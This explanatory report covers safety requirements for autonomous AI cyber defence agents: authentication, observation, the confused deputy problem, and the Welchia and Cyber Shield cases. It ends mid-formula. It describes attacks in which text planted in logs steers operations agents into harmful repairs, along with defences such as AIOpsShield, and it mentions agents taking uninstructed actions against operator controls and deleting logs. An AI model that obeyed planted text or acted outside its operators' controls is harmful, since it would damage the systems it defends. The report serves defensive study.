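# Requirements for safe autonomous action in cyber defence

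## What autonomous cyber defence is and how it can do harm

Autonomous cyber defence is the use of software that detects attacks on a computer network and acts against them without a person approving each action. The software may cut a machine off from the network, cancel a user's credentials, block traffic from an address or patch vulnerable code. Most large organisations leave such decisions to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches their systems and responds to attacks. An autonomous system takes over some of these decisions, mainly because an attack can finish before anyone in the SOC reads the alert.

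*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a study by the Alan Turing Institute and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that the term meant "markedly different things to different people", and that researchers had worked much more on autonomous detection than on autonomous action. The study opens with HermeticWiper, a program that Russia launched against Ukraine the night before the 2022 invasion and that left computers unable to start. Within hours, engineers had analysed it and supplied signatures for detecting it, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month into the war.

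Detection is of limited use unless someone or something acts on it. But software that can isolate an intruder's machine can also isolate anyone else's, and whether it is safe to let software act depends largely on four properties. Authentication means proving that an agent, person, command or piece of data is genuine. Observation covers both the system's view of the network and people's view of the system. Authorisation is the set of rules, made by someone entitled to make them, on which actions the system may take, on what and when. Reversibility is whether an action's effects can be undone, and if so by whom, how completely and how fast.

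### From alert to containment

Suppose a laptop in a company's finance department starts reading stored passwords at two in the morning, then logs in to a payroll server for the first time. Monitoring software on the laptop records this, and a detection rule raises an alert. The next step is triage, which means checking whether the alert is related to others from the same night, whether the addresses involved appear on lists of known threats, and how urgent it is. If the alert looks serious, the next step is to investigate whose account was used, which other machines it touched and how the intruder got in. The decision that follows might be to isolate the laptop, end the account's sessions or wait for more evidence. Defenders call the first two containment, which means limiting an intruder's reach. Containment often takes only a command to software already on the laptop, and repair comes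 afterwards.

Working software exists for every step up to and including containment. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 274 papers on AI agents in security, and several of the systems it describes cover the early steps. One clusters alerts and suppresses repeats. Another looks up each alert in a store of threat intelligence and drafts a response plan. A third, CORTEX, divides triage among separate agents for behaviour, evidence and reasoning, and produces a verdict that an analyst can check.

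Shahriar and colleagues found 27 papers on detection, nine on triage and only six on response. They write that fully autonomous response is uncommon because quarantining a machine or disabling a connection can have serious consequences for the organisation. The finance laptop, for example, may belong to a payroll clerk who is running a badly written script the night before payday. The alert is then a false positive (harmless activity judged to be an attack), and isolating the laptop means that nobody gets paid.

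### Rules, playbooks and agents

Quite different kinds of software can press the button, and they go wrong in different ways.

The oldest kind is fixed automation. A rule written in advance ties one condition to one action, such as quarantining a file if it matches known malware or locking an account after ten wrong passwords. The designers can list everything the system will ever do, which is a considerable advantage, but the rule also fires in circumstances its author never foresaw.

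Playbook tools combine such actions. A playbook is a sequence of steps for responding to one kind of incident, and the tool runs a machine-readable version of it, fetching data from one product and sending commands to another. The playbook can branch, or pause at a marked point until a person approves. The tool handles only incidents for which someone has written a playbook.

Reinforcement learning produces less predictable agents. An agent practises in a simulated network, called a gym, and learns by trial and error which actions raise its score, called the reward. Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy involved in the UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, describes the aim as finding the best response and recovery actions after an attack is detected. What the agent can do depends on how its designers modelled the network. An article by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin contrasts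 two agents. One treats each computer as a black box, either infected or clean, and can only isolate or repair it. The other works inside the computer, monitors processes and users, and can kill a process or lock a user out. The reward matters just as much, because an agent that lost points only for infections could score very well by disconnecting everything. In 2023, Lohn and colleagues found that nobody had yet put an autonomous cyber defence system into operational use. The training networks were rudimentary compared with real ones, and the agents considered fewer possibilities than agents that play Go.

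The newest kind is the agent built on a large language model, the sort of AI model behind chatbots. Shahriar and colleagues define it as a system in which the model plans, calls tools, acts on an outside environment and adjusts to the results. Such agents attract most of the current interest because they can read log formats and threat reports that no rule was written to handle. The same ability exposes them to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in the data so that the model treats it as an instruction. This is a problem for a defence agent because attackers write some of what it reads.

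How much freedom an agent has is separate from how capable it is. Shahriar and colleagues point out that two agents can run on the same model and differ only in whether a person approves an action before it happens.

### How many published agents can act

The same survey's figures on which agent systems can execute actions need careful interpretation. All 47 offensive systems in the literature can do so, as can 30 of the 35 defensive ones (85.7%), so defence appears nearly level with offence.

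The catch is in what counts as executing. Shahriar and colleagues sort systems into four levels of autonomy:

- Level 0 only makes recommendations.
- Level 1 is a copilot that assists a human operator.
- Level 2 carries out parts of a job and needs approval at critical points.
- Level 3 works from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

The survey's figures for execution include all systems at Level 1 and above, including copilots. Without the copilots, 44 of the 47 offensive systems remain (94%), but only 15 of the 35 defensive ones (43%). At Level 3, there are 39 offensive systems (83%) and five defensive ones (14%). A defensive system can reach Level 3 without interacting with a live network. The survey's example is a threat intelligence system, and threat intelligence mostly involves reading and writing reports.

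These are also counts of research papers, so they are poor evidence of what companies have installed. They are based on the authority that designers gave each system, they exclude systems that serve both attack and defence, and many of the offensive agents ran in sandboxes where they could do no real damage. The counts are better evidence of what researchers think it prudent to build. Shahriar and colleagues read them this way, as showing a deliberate restriction that reflects acceptable risk as well as technical ability.

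### Why a defender's mistake costs more

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, bluntly explained the reasons for that restriction in *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026). Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote the piece, which starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that the attacker's problems are all technical and "all defensive problems are political problems".

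*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) makes its case in three steps. First, an attacker's work has a clear measure of success, such as whether an exploit works or malware calls home. Automated tools do well with that sort of signal because they can keep trying until it appears. Defensive work often has no such signal, since a quiet network may be safe or may contain a careful intruder. Second, a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a defender experiments on systems that have to keep running. A bad patch can cut off remote access for the whole staff, and a new firewall rule can stop the tills. Third, the paper concludes from these two points that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Apart from the fact that they "can't shout at an attacker over the phone", some board members would see little difference between an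 attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defence with the same result.

Defenders are also held up by organisational decisions that an AI product can't sign off. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, cites the NCSC's examples: getting money to replace an old server, finding a time when patching is allowed, and winning approval for a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break.

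The point about live systems seems very hard to dispute. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes much the same point, arguing that attackers, especially those who don't mind collateral damage, have less to lose when their AI fails. The point about signals is too sweeping. Patching has quite a good signal, since a tester can rerun the original exploit on the repaired program to see whether it still works. But a patch also has to keep the program working, a requirement attackers don't face. Shahriar and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which even the best repair agents of the time had low success rates once their patches had to pass tests of both security and function.

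Defenders have advantages too. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several, including that defenders shape the contested network, can observe it, and can put computing power where they need it. These advantages don't cancel the harm of a mistaken action, but they do suggest that defenders can gain a good deal from AI before they let it change anything.

Official advice generally favours automating low-risk tasks. Chismon suggests starting with uses such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts, and judging the risk of any automation by its reach, impact, predictability and reversibility, and by how critical the systems involved are. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from several national agencies, likewise treats repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks as the natural ones to automate.

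The pressure to go further comes from the speed of attacks, but fast attacks predate AI agents. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), a polemic against fighting AI with AI, gives the example of the 2017 ransomware WannaCry, which spread between and within networks without human direction and reached between 3 million and 16 million computers. Machine-speed defence also has a discouraging history.

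### The Welchia worm

In August 2003 a worm named Blaster, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spread through Windows computers using a flaw in the DCOM RPC component. The following week someone released a second worm, Welchia, to remove it. *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (Naraine, 2003) reports that Welchia entered through the same flaw, or through another in Microsoft's web server software, then looked for Blaster's file and deleted it. Next it tried to download Microsoft's patch from the official update site, installed it and restarted the computer.

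Welchia looked for new machines to infect by sending pings, short messages that check whether a machine is there. Thousands of infected machines pinging at once swamped company networks and cut off critical servers, and the security firm Symantec reported "severe disruptions" inside large enterprises. According to Smarter MSP, a trade blog, the traffic shut down the US Navy's unclassified network, which Blaster had never infected, and forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand. The damage varied, however. Welchia reached the State Department the next month, and Internet News' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* reports that the department's visa-checking system was down for a few hours and quotes a description of the outage as "not a major problem".

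All four properties were missing. A machine's owner could not verify who had sent the program or whether it was what it appeared to be, since it came in through the same vulnerability as the malware it removed. Its only information about the network was a file name and the replies to its pings, so it kept pinging while the network failed around it, and administrators had no console to monitor it. Nobody entitled to restart those computers had agreed to it. There was also no way to recall it, and Vincent Weafer of Symantec said that administrators would have to go from desktop to desktop and disinfect by hand. The worm's author had built in one limit, a self-deletion date of 1 January 2004.

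Welchia did harm even though the patch it applied was correct and Microsoft was urging everyone to install it. Welchia was simple, fixed automation with no AI, so the harm did not come from a model's error. Permission alone would not have been enough to prevent harm either. In July 2024, a faulty update that the security firm CrowdStrike sent to its own customers crashed millions of Windows machines.

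### What experts asked for in 2023

Twenty years after Welchia, Lohn and colleagues interviewed experts inside and outside government about what a trustworthy autonomous system would need, and drew six requirements from the interviews. The last column of the table below relates each requirement to the four properties.

| Requirement | What it demands | Nearest property |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | The system copes as threats change | None directly |
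| Auditability | It logs its decisions and the reasons for them, for later review | Observation; evidence on authorisation |
| Directability | Human operators can redirect or terminate it | Authorisation; the halting side of reversibility |
| Observability | People get enough data to follow the situation and judge the system's performance | Observation |
| Security | Nobody can leak, steal or compromise the system or its agents | Authentication, in part |
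| Transferability | It works on real networks that differ from the one it trained on | None directly |

Adaptability and transferability do not fit the four properties closely because they concern competence. An agent could have all four properties and still perform very badly on an unfamiliar network. The two still affect safety indirectly, because an agent far from its training conditions will misjudge more of what it sees.

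The more striking gap is that none of the six requires anyone to be able to undo what the system has done. Directability lets an operator stop the system, but the payroll laptop it isolated an hour ago stays isolated. Authorisation has no entry of its own either, though the report recommends that policymakers set thresholds of capability and trustworthiness that match the risk of the decisions an agent may make, perhaps along the lines of the levels of autonomy for vehicles. The experts were describing systems that nobody had yet put to serious use, which may be why the list covers monitoring and directing a system better than repairing the damage it does. By September 2026, reversibility was one of the NCSC's five tests.

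### Cyber Shield

The largest public plan to build such a system is Britain's Cyber Shield, which the NCSC set out in July 2026. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes it as a national capability for finding and fixing weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. It centres on "red" AI agents that probe systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend them in real time, both under the control of the organisations that own the systems. The NCSC argues for the plan on the grounds that attackers with AI can do in minutes what used to take weeks.

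The plan names six functions, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* summarises:

- AI reliable and explainable enough for use on live systems at scale
- federated agents that individual organisations control and that communicate securely
- agents that discover and mitigate vulnerabilities by themselves
- sharing between organisations in real time, so that what one learns helps another to contain an intruder
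- automated scanning of important UK internet addresses
- rapid mitigation across the whole country, such as blocking known malicious domains

The scanning already exists in some form, The Record reports, but fully autonomous fixing does not, and the NCSC has given no timeline. The risks also differ under Chismon's five tests. A national block on a domain has enormous reach, but a mistaken entry can be taken off the list. An automatic patch to a hospital's booking system affects one hospital, but its effects are harder to predict and may be much harder to undo.

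*Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (Computer Weekly, 2026) reports that outside experts welcomed the idea but doubted its delivery. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio said that most of the organisations concerned still struggle with old infrastructure and slow patching, so defence won't run at machine speed in practice. He added that the scheme might amplify existing weaknesses without more detail on identity, data quality, supply chains and governance, and he asked whether public bodies could keep paying for it. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a training firm, asked whether anyone would act on the findings of a huge vulnerability scanner or whether they would "disappear into the abyss". Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at CybaVerse, thought the plan was aimed at the wrong attacks because, in his experience, breaches today come from weak passwords, poorly enforced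 multi-factor authentication and misconfigured systems.

Events lend some support to Jepson's objection. Martin noted in late September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the intelligence agencies' warning in June, but that no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared. That covers only a few months, however, and Pete Luban of AttackIQ, another security firm, told Computer Weekly that defenders could not wait for AI-driven attacks to mature before adapting.

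The NCSC has raised the most serious doubt. Two months after the plan, Chismon acknowledged that making autonomous defensive action safe enough to deploy was still unsolved, and told organisations to keep improving their security "the traditional way" in the meantime. He promised a research agenda on AI for cyber defence as part of Cyber Shield. In October the NCSC (2026) added a chapter on AI to its research problem book.

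## Authenticating agents, commands and evidence

Suppose the server that manages the company's machines receives the order to isolate the finance laptop. Before the server carries it out, it matters which agent sent the order, who told that agent to act, and whether the data behind the decision is genuine. Confirming one of these can easily make it harder to notice that another is unconfirmed. For example, a valid login may show that the order came from the company's own agent, but the alert that prompted it could still be false.

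If nobody checks which agent is acting, an impostor can use the defence system's powers. Agents prove their identity to other software with secret keys or tokens. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that attackers can steal these credentials when organisations leave them unchanged, share them between agents or protect them poorly. An attacker using stolen credentials is hard to spot, because detection tools look for unusual behaviour, and isolating machines is normal for a defence agent.

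If nobody checks who gave a command, the real agent can carry out orders from an unauthorized person. The same guidance describes an agent that installs patches and can write almost anywhere on the company's devices. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs.

False data is harmful even when the agent is genuine and its orders are legitimate. For example, an intruder who can make a healthy server look infected can trick the defenders into switching it off.

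### Official guidance and NIST's project

Most of the concrete official advice comes from the same guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced on 1 May. Six agencies wrote it: CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

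The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, its paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. One of the three suggested use cases is an agent that analyses security information and then recommends or takes action. Much of the paper consists of questions, including what counts as strong authentication for an AI agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The demonstration project was still only planned at that point. The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, now uses the term "SI agents", where SI stands for "super intelligence",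 on its web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which still invites comments.

Six agencies are telling organisations to authenticate their agents strongly, while NIST is still asking what that would involve. These positions are more compatible than they sound because the components are old. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, argues that organisations can use existing standards to issue short-lived, narrowly limited credentials, but that those standards will need further development for agents.

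### One authenticated action, step by step

Take the order to isolate the laptop again, this time in a company that follows the guidance.

The agencies want developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal", an entity that other systems recognise separately, with its own keys or certificates. The agent keeps a private key, and the organisation issues a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to this agent. Another system can then verify the agent's identity by sending it a fresh number to sign and checking the signature against the public key, without seeing the private key. SPIFFE, a framework that Booth and colleagues are considering for their project, issues identities like this to running software.

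The usual shortcut is to let the agent use a person's login. NIST calls this a bad idea in all contexts, chiefly because it destroys accountability. If an analyst gives the defence agent her password and a laptop is later isolated, the log will list the action under her name, and nobody will be able to tell whether she or the agent did it.

To act on the laptop, the agent also needs a credential that the management server accepts. Many organisations use an API key, a fixed string of characters that a program sends with each request. An API key doesn't prove identity, because anyone with a copy can use it, and people often leave copies in configuration files and logs. The guidance recommends that an agent obtain credentials only when it needs them for a high-impact action, and that they expire when the job is complete. The company's agent might receive a token that lasts five minutes and works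 on one server for one laptop. A thief could still use the token within those five minutes, so some systems also require the caller to prove that it holds a private key tied to the token.

Short-lived credentials can leave an agent unable to act during an attack. If it needs a new token for every job, it can't work while the service that issues tokens is down, and a capable intruder may well try to take that service down first. Defenders have to protect the service as carefully as they protect the agent.

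The agent now connects to the server using mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, the browser checks the website's certificate but the website doesn't check the browser's. In mutual TLS, both ends present certificates and prove that they hold the matching keys. A defence system needs both checks because an intruder posing as the agent could get the server to isolate machines, and an impostor posing as the server could accept the agent's order and report success while leaving the infected laptop connected.

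The agencies recommend mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation", which means that a sender can't later deny having sent a message, but mutual TLS doesn't ensure this. Both ends of a TLS connection share the keys that protect the messages, so a recording of the traffic can't prove to an outsider which end wrote a given message. A signature on the command itself can prove which end wrote it, and the guidance separately recommends signing authorised commands.

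Next, the server looks the agent up in a registry of approved agents. It refuses any agent or key that the registry doesn't list, even if the certificate is otherwise valid. Under the guidance, operators should also periodically compare the registry with the agents actually running. Many would probably find agents they didn't know about. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey from April 2026 in which 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems. The security vendor Token Security commissioned the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

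Altered software may still hold an approved key, and attestation is a way to check for this. Typically, something the agent can't change, such as a security chip or the host system beneath it, computes and signs a digital fingerprint of the agent's code. The server compares this with the fingerprint of the approved version. The guidance recommends similar integrity checks for task definitions and constraints, so that nobody can change them unnoticed. However, the behaviour of an agent built on a language model depends on the text it has read as well as its code, so two copies with the same fingerprint may act differently.

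The server also has to establish whose decision it is carrying out. If the SOC's shift leader ordered the isolation, a signature on the command shows that it came from the shift leader's key and that nobody changed it in transit. An autonomous system often acts without such an order, and the server then has to authenticate the permission given in advance, including who issued it and whether it is still in force. The agencies want a central service to check identity and permission at every request. They describe a customer-support agent that relied on permissions it had stored at start-up. An attacker who took over a scheduling component used those stale permissions to reach sensitive account functions, then moved on to the agents that handled billing and refunds.

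Once the laptop is off the network, the server records which agent requested the disconnection, with which key, on whose authority and because of which alert. Booth and colleagues want to tie each action to the agent's identity and from there to a human authorisation. Under the guidance, agents should also have no write access to logs, since an intruder who controlled the agent could otherwise erase the evidence. The record is useful later only if any alteration can be detected, which is the purpose of tamper-evident logs.

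### When a person approves

Adding human approval to this sequence strengthens it less than one might expect, because a signed approval proves that someone used the approver's key but not that the approver read the request.

NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which an agent asks for permission so often that people click "allow" to keep the work moving. Attackers already exploit the same weakness in ordinary logins by sending someone repeated authentication prompts until the person accepts one. A SOC analyst who has approved forty correct isolations since midnight may not look closely at the next. Fisher and Galluzzo add that some agents can ask people for extra information during a task. If an agent obtains a password this way, it can impersonate the person whose approval was supposed to control it.

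### Between organisations

These checks work best inside a single organisation, which can issue all the certificates and keep the registry. But under Britain's Cyber Shield plan, agents in different organisations would exchange information during an attack. A hospital's agent would need a way to check that a warning came from, say, the tax authority's agent, and to know how carefully the tax authority runs its registry.

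Nobody seems to have settled how to authenticate AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (August 2026) reported that the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the US government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of their initial work. Agent identity also came up repeatedly at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) names three groups that discussed it there and observes that much of the discussion concerned old problems in authentication and delegation that AI makes faster and larger.

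### The confused deputy

An agent can pass every check described so far and still be working for an attacker. Security engineers call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone with little authority gets it to use its greater authority for them. The attacker doesn't have to steal the program's key or change its code.

The guidance gives the example of an agent that handles a company's purchasing. For convenience, the company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, when it installs the agent. Other agents gradually start relying on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to send carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments, which the attacker could not have done directly. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, so nobody notices the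 attack for some time.

A defence agent would make a particularly useful deputy because its job is to cut off machines and cancel accounts. For example, a company's agent might accept requests from a help-desk chat. Someone with an ordinary staff account could then get the finance director's laptop isolated by reporting that it was behaving strangely. The log would correctly record the agent's identity, the valid token and the unmodified code, but it would be misleading about who wanted the laptop isolated.

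To solve this, the system needs to keep track of the original requester and check that person's authority as well as the agent's. Better credentials for the agent wouldn't help, because its credentials weren't the weak point. Fisher and Galluzzo mention a specification called Transaction Tokens, which would carry this information along a chain of people and agents so that authority shrinks with each delegation. The help-desk request would then reach the management server with the authority of an ordinary member of staff, and the server could refuse it. The agencies also want strict limits on each agent's permissions, so that an attacker gains less by deceiving it.

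Requester tracking works only if there is a request, but an attacker can also influence a defence agent without making one, by appearing in the data it reads.

### Telemetry that attackers help to write

A defence system judges what is happening from telemetry, which is the logs, alerts and measurements that the network produces. Much of this describes what outsiders did, and it often includes text they supplied. When someone tries to log in with a username that doesn't exist, the server may record the name exactly as they typed it. A web server commonly records the address a visitor requested and the visitor's own description of their browser.

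*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which presents a system for investigating intrusions into cloud services, assumes that an attacker can write text that appears word for word in the logs. If a language model reads those logs, the attacker can use them for prompt injection. The problem is worse with decoys, which are fake files and accounts that defenders plant to attract intruders, because an intruder who can write to a decoy can be fairly sure that a defender will read the result.

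Telemetry can be false in two ways, which need different remedies. First, someone may tamper with records on their way from the machine to the defender. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests comparing the events that a machine sent with those that arrived, and looking for a single source that accounts for a suspicious share of the results. Signing each record at its source also helps. Second, an uncompromised server may accurately record false information that a visitor sent. Neither measure helps in this case, and the signature is valid because the server did write the record and nobody has changed it since.

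*HunterAgent* (2026) tested an agent that reconstructs intrusions from incomplete logs, against an attacker who knew how the agent worked. When the attacker added a small quantity of false records to one channel of telemetry, the agent's precision (the share of its findings that were true) fell from 90.4% to 81.7%, while its recall (the share of real events that it found) barely changed. The false records did little to hide the intrusion, but they led the agent to report more events that hadn't happened. An analyst reading a report might catch such mistakes, but a system that acts on its own findings could isolate machines that nobody had attacked.

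*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of misleading material in the reference documents that AI security agents consult, found that the agents were most vulnerable to claims they couldn't easily test. This supports the agencies' advice to confirm critical facts from more than one source, though doing so only helps if the attacker hasn't tampered with all of them.

### An experiment on operations agents

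*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an outsider could control an agent through telemetry alone. AIOps, short for AI for IT operations, uses agents to keep computer systems running. An alert or a schedule starts the agent, which reads the telemetry, looks for the cause of the fault and proposes or carries out a repair.

The attacker in the study knew nothing about the agent and could only use the application's public interface, as any customer could. They caused errors there, which the application logged along with some of the text they had submitted. That text contained a plausible but false explanation of the errors and a harmful fix.

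The researchers used three test applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service), two agent designs and two language models. They tried to make the agents carry out three kinds of harmful repair: adding a malicious source of software, returning to a version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. An attack succeeded if the agent's repair matched the one the attacker wanted. A separate language model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

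On average, 90% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 97% on the social network and 82% on the hotel service, where the logging format garbled much of the planted text. Attacks succeeded 84% of the time against the newer language model, GPT-4.1, and 96% of the time against GPT-4o. Even GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the 90% average is a poor guide to current models, which may well be harder to fool. However, an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

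Conventional prompt injection was far less effective. In a smaller test, the researchers planted text that openly tried to redirect the agent. The attack failed every time, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of the runs. The false explanations were harder to recognise because the agent's task was to find a cause and a repair, and the log appeared to contain both. The false explanations also consistently evaded three tools designed to detect prompt injection, including products from Microsoft and Meta.

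Pasquini and colleagues found that the agents often added accurate details that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the software in use, to the false diagnosis. This should worry anyone who relies on a human reviewer, because the details made the diagnosis look better researched than it was.

The paper also cites two earlier studies in which attackers steered agents trained with reinforcement learning by altering the signals the agents received. Those attackers had already broken into the network, whereas the operations agents were vulnerable to someone with no more access than a customer.

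### Hiding the attacker's words from the agent

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that relies on the regular structure of most telemetry. Before deployment, the defender sends a harmless marker through all the application's inputs and notes which log fields it appears in. Outsiders can evidently write to those fields, so the tool marks them as untrusted. Once deployed, it replaces their contents with neutral labels before the agent reads the log. Each username always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one account failed to log in forty times, but not what the visitor typed. Human investigators keep the original log.

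When the researchers repeated the attacks with this filter in place, none succeeded, and the agents did their ordinary work about as well as before. The filter can still fail if the defender misses an input, or if the telemetry is too irregular for the tool to separate trusted from untrusted text. It also does not protect against attacks that reach the agent another way, such as through a malicious tool.

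Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to transfer readily to AI-run SOCs, and leave that risk for future research to investigate. They are probably right about the attack, because a SOC agent reads much the same data in much the same way. It is less clear that the defence would transfer, because it depends on the agent having little use for text written by visitors. The researchers checked this for operations work, but in security work that text is often the evidence. A strange web address in a request may show an analyst which flaw the intruder tried to exploit. An agent that saw only a neutral label in its place would be harder to deceive but worse at recognising attacks.

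A less drastic approach is to let the agent read the text but record where it came from. Booth and colleagues' areas of interest include tracking the provenance of prompts and data to inform decisions about what an agent may do. A system might then treat text from an unknown source as a reason to investigate a server, but require independent evidence before shutting the server down.

### Genuine agents that do harm

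Even perfect authentication would leave the payroll clerk's laptop at risk. The company's own agent had valid permission and acted on accurate telemetry about the clerk's script, but it drew the wrong conclusion. Authentication would not have stopped CrowdStrike's faulty update either, because the update was genuine.

US agencies now plan for agents that break their operators' rules. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the actions. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. An agent in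 such an incident could have a valid certificate, a fresh token and unmodified code.

Authentication makes a misbehaving agent easier to stop if each agent has its own key, because the operator can remove that agent from the registry and leave the others running. If ten defence agents share a key, revoking it disables all ten, possibly in the middle of an attack.

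## Observing the network and the defence system

The agent needs to know what the machines it acts on are used for and when they are needed, and analysts need to know why the agent acted. The agent that isolated the payroll clerk's laptop had accurate telemetry, but it had no record of what the laptop was for or that isolating it would disrupt payday. An analyst who noticed the laptop drop off the network might have had no record of why the agent had isolated it.

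### Assets, dependencies and planned changes

A defence system needs an inventory of the organisation's devices, accounts and services, partly to work out which machine an alert refers to. Logs often identify a machine by its network address, and many networks assign an address to one device for a few hours and then to another. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an AI assistant they built for a university's security operations centre. The assistant traces an address to a person by looking up which device held the address, then who registered that device. A system that looked up the current holder instead of the holder at the time of the alert could isolate the wrong laptop.

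The inventory also shows which pieces of evidence belong together. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested detection software on a simulated network modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Without the device inventory, the software treated a person's laptop and account as unrelated, each with half the evidence, and false positives rose by 64%.

Some devices are missing from the inventory. The Computer Weekly opinion piece *Assume autonomy* lists unmanaged devices, industrial equipment and remote machines as the parts of a network that organisations understand least, and warns that AI-driven defence without basic visibility risks becoming "automated guesswork". An unmanaged device runs none of the organisation's monitoring software, so it can't raise an alert. If an intruder takes over an unmanaged security camera and uses it to log in to a file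 server, the first alert comes from the server. If the defence system then isolates the server, staff lose access to their files while the intruder still controls the camera.

A wrong action involving industrial equipment can have physical effects, and the controllers that run pumps and production lines often can't run monitoring software. A defence system might block odd messages between an office computer and an unknown address, when the address belongs to a controller and operators use the computer to monitor the plant.

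An out-of-date inventory can be more dangerous than a missing one. If a hospital moves its booking system onto a test server but the inventory still lists the server as a test machine, the software may treat it with no more care than any other test machine.

The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, guidance from December 2026, suggests a way to find some of these gaps. The organisation scans its own internet addresses from outside, then compares the results with its inventory and with the list of systems that its security provider monitors. The scan should find the forgotten customer portal, but it won't find a camera that is reachable only from inside the building. The guidance also recommends a simple dependency map of the systems, suppliers and business functions that would suffer if a service went down. Such a map could have shown the link between the clerk's laptop and everyone's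 pay.

Planned changes matter because ordinary maintenance can look much like an attack. New programs appear on many machines at once, administrators log in at odd hours, and backups copy whole databases overnight. In Canale's simulation, detectors that ignored the time of day raised alerts about nightly backups. The software also missed attacks. A program that nobody has run before is normally a useful clue, but when the simulated company installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the software gave this clue less weight, and its detection of attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. A record of approved installations would help to distinguish harmless new programs from malicious ones.

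Some of this knowledge is not in a form that software can look up. Banstola and colleagues' assistant labelled 40 alerts "uncertain", and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 concerned the same thing, a service that makes a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set up such services. The researchers describe the missing fact as a base rate "that lives in the analyst's head".

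### When a search finds nothing

A log search may return nothing because there was no attack, because the system searched in the wrong place, or because the sensor had stopped working.

AI agents often ignore the last two. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity that included an attack, and gave 1,247 of the resulting alerts to agents built in five common ways. Each agent had to search the logs and then either dismiss the alert or pass it to an analyst. When an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the alerts that came from the attack. One design dismissed 98.6% of these alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned some.

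All five designs used GPT-4.1, and newer models may well be more careful. But none of the designs checked whether the agent had searched enough before it closed an alert, and a better model doesn't add that check by itself. Tsegai and colleagues built a sixth design, AIDA, which records empty results separately from failed searches and accepts neither as evidence that the activity was harmless.

Telemetry can also arrive late. Canale replayed events faster than the software could process them. When the software queued the excess, it lost no attacks but fell hours or even days behind. Discarding the excess kept the delay at about a minute but lost some attacks. A system acting on six-hour-old events might isolate a machine that an engineer has already cleaned. Before it acts, it needs to check how old its telemetry is and whether each sensor is still reporting, even if nobody has forged anything.

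### The base-rate problem

A good detector with a complete view of the network will still raise mostly false alerts if attacks are rare enough. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed this with Bayes' rule. Write I for an event that belongs to an intrusion and A for an alert. The chance that an alert is real is then

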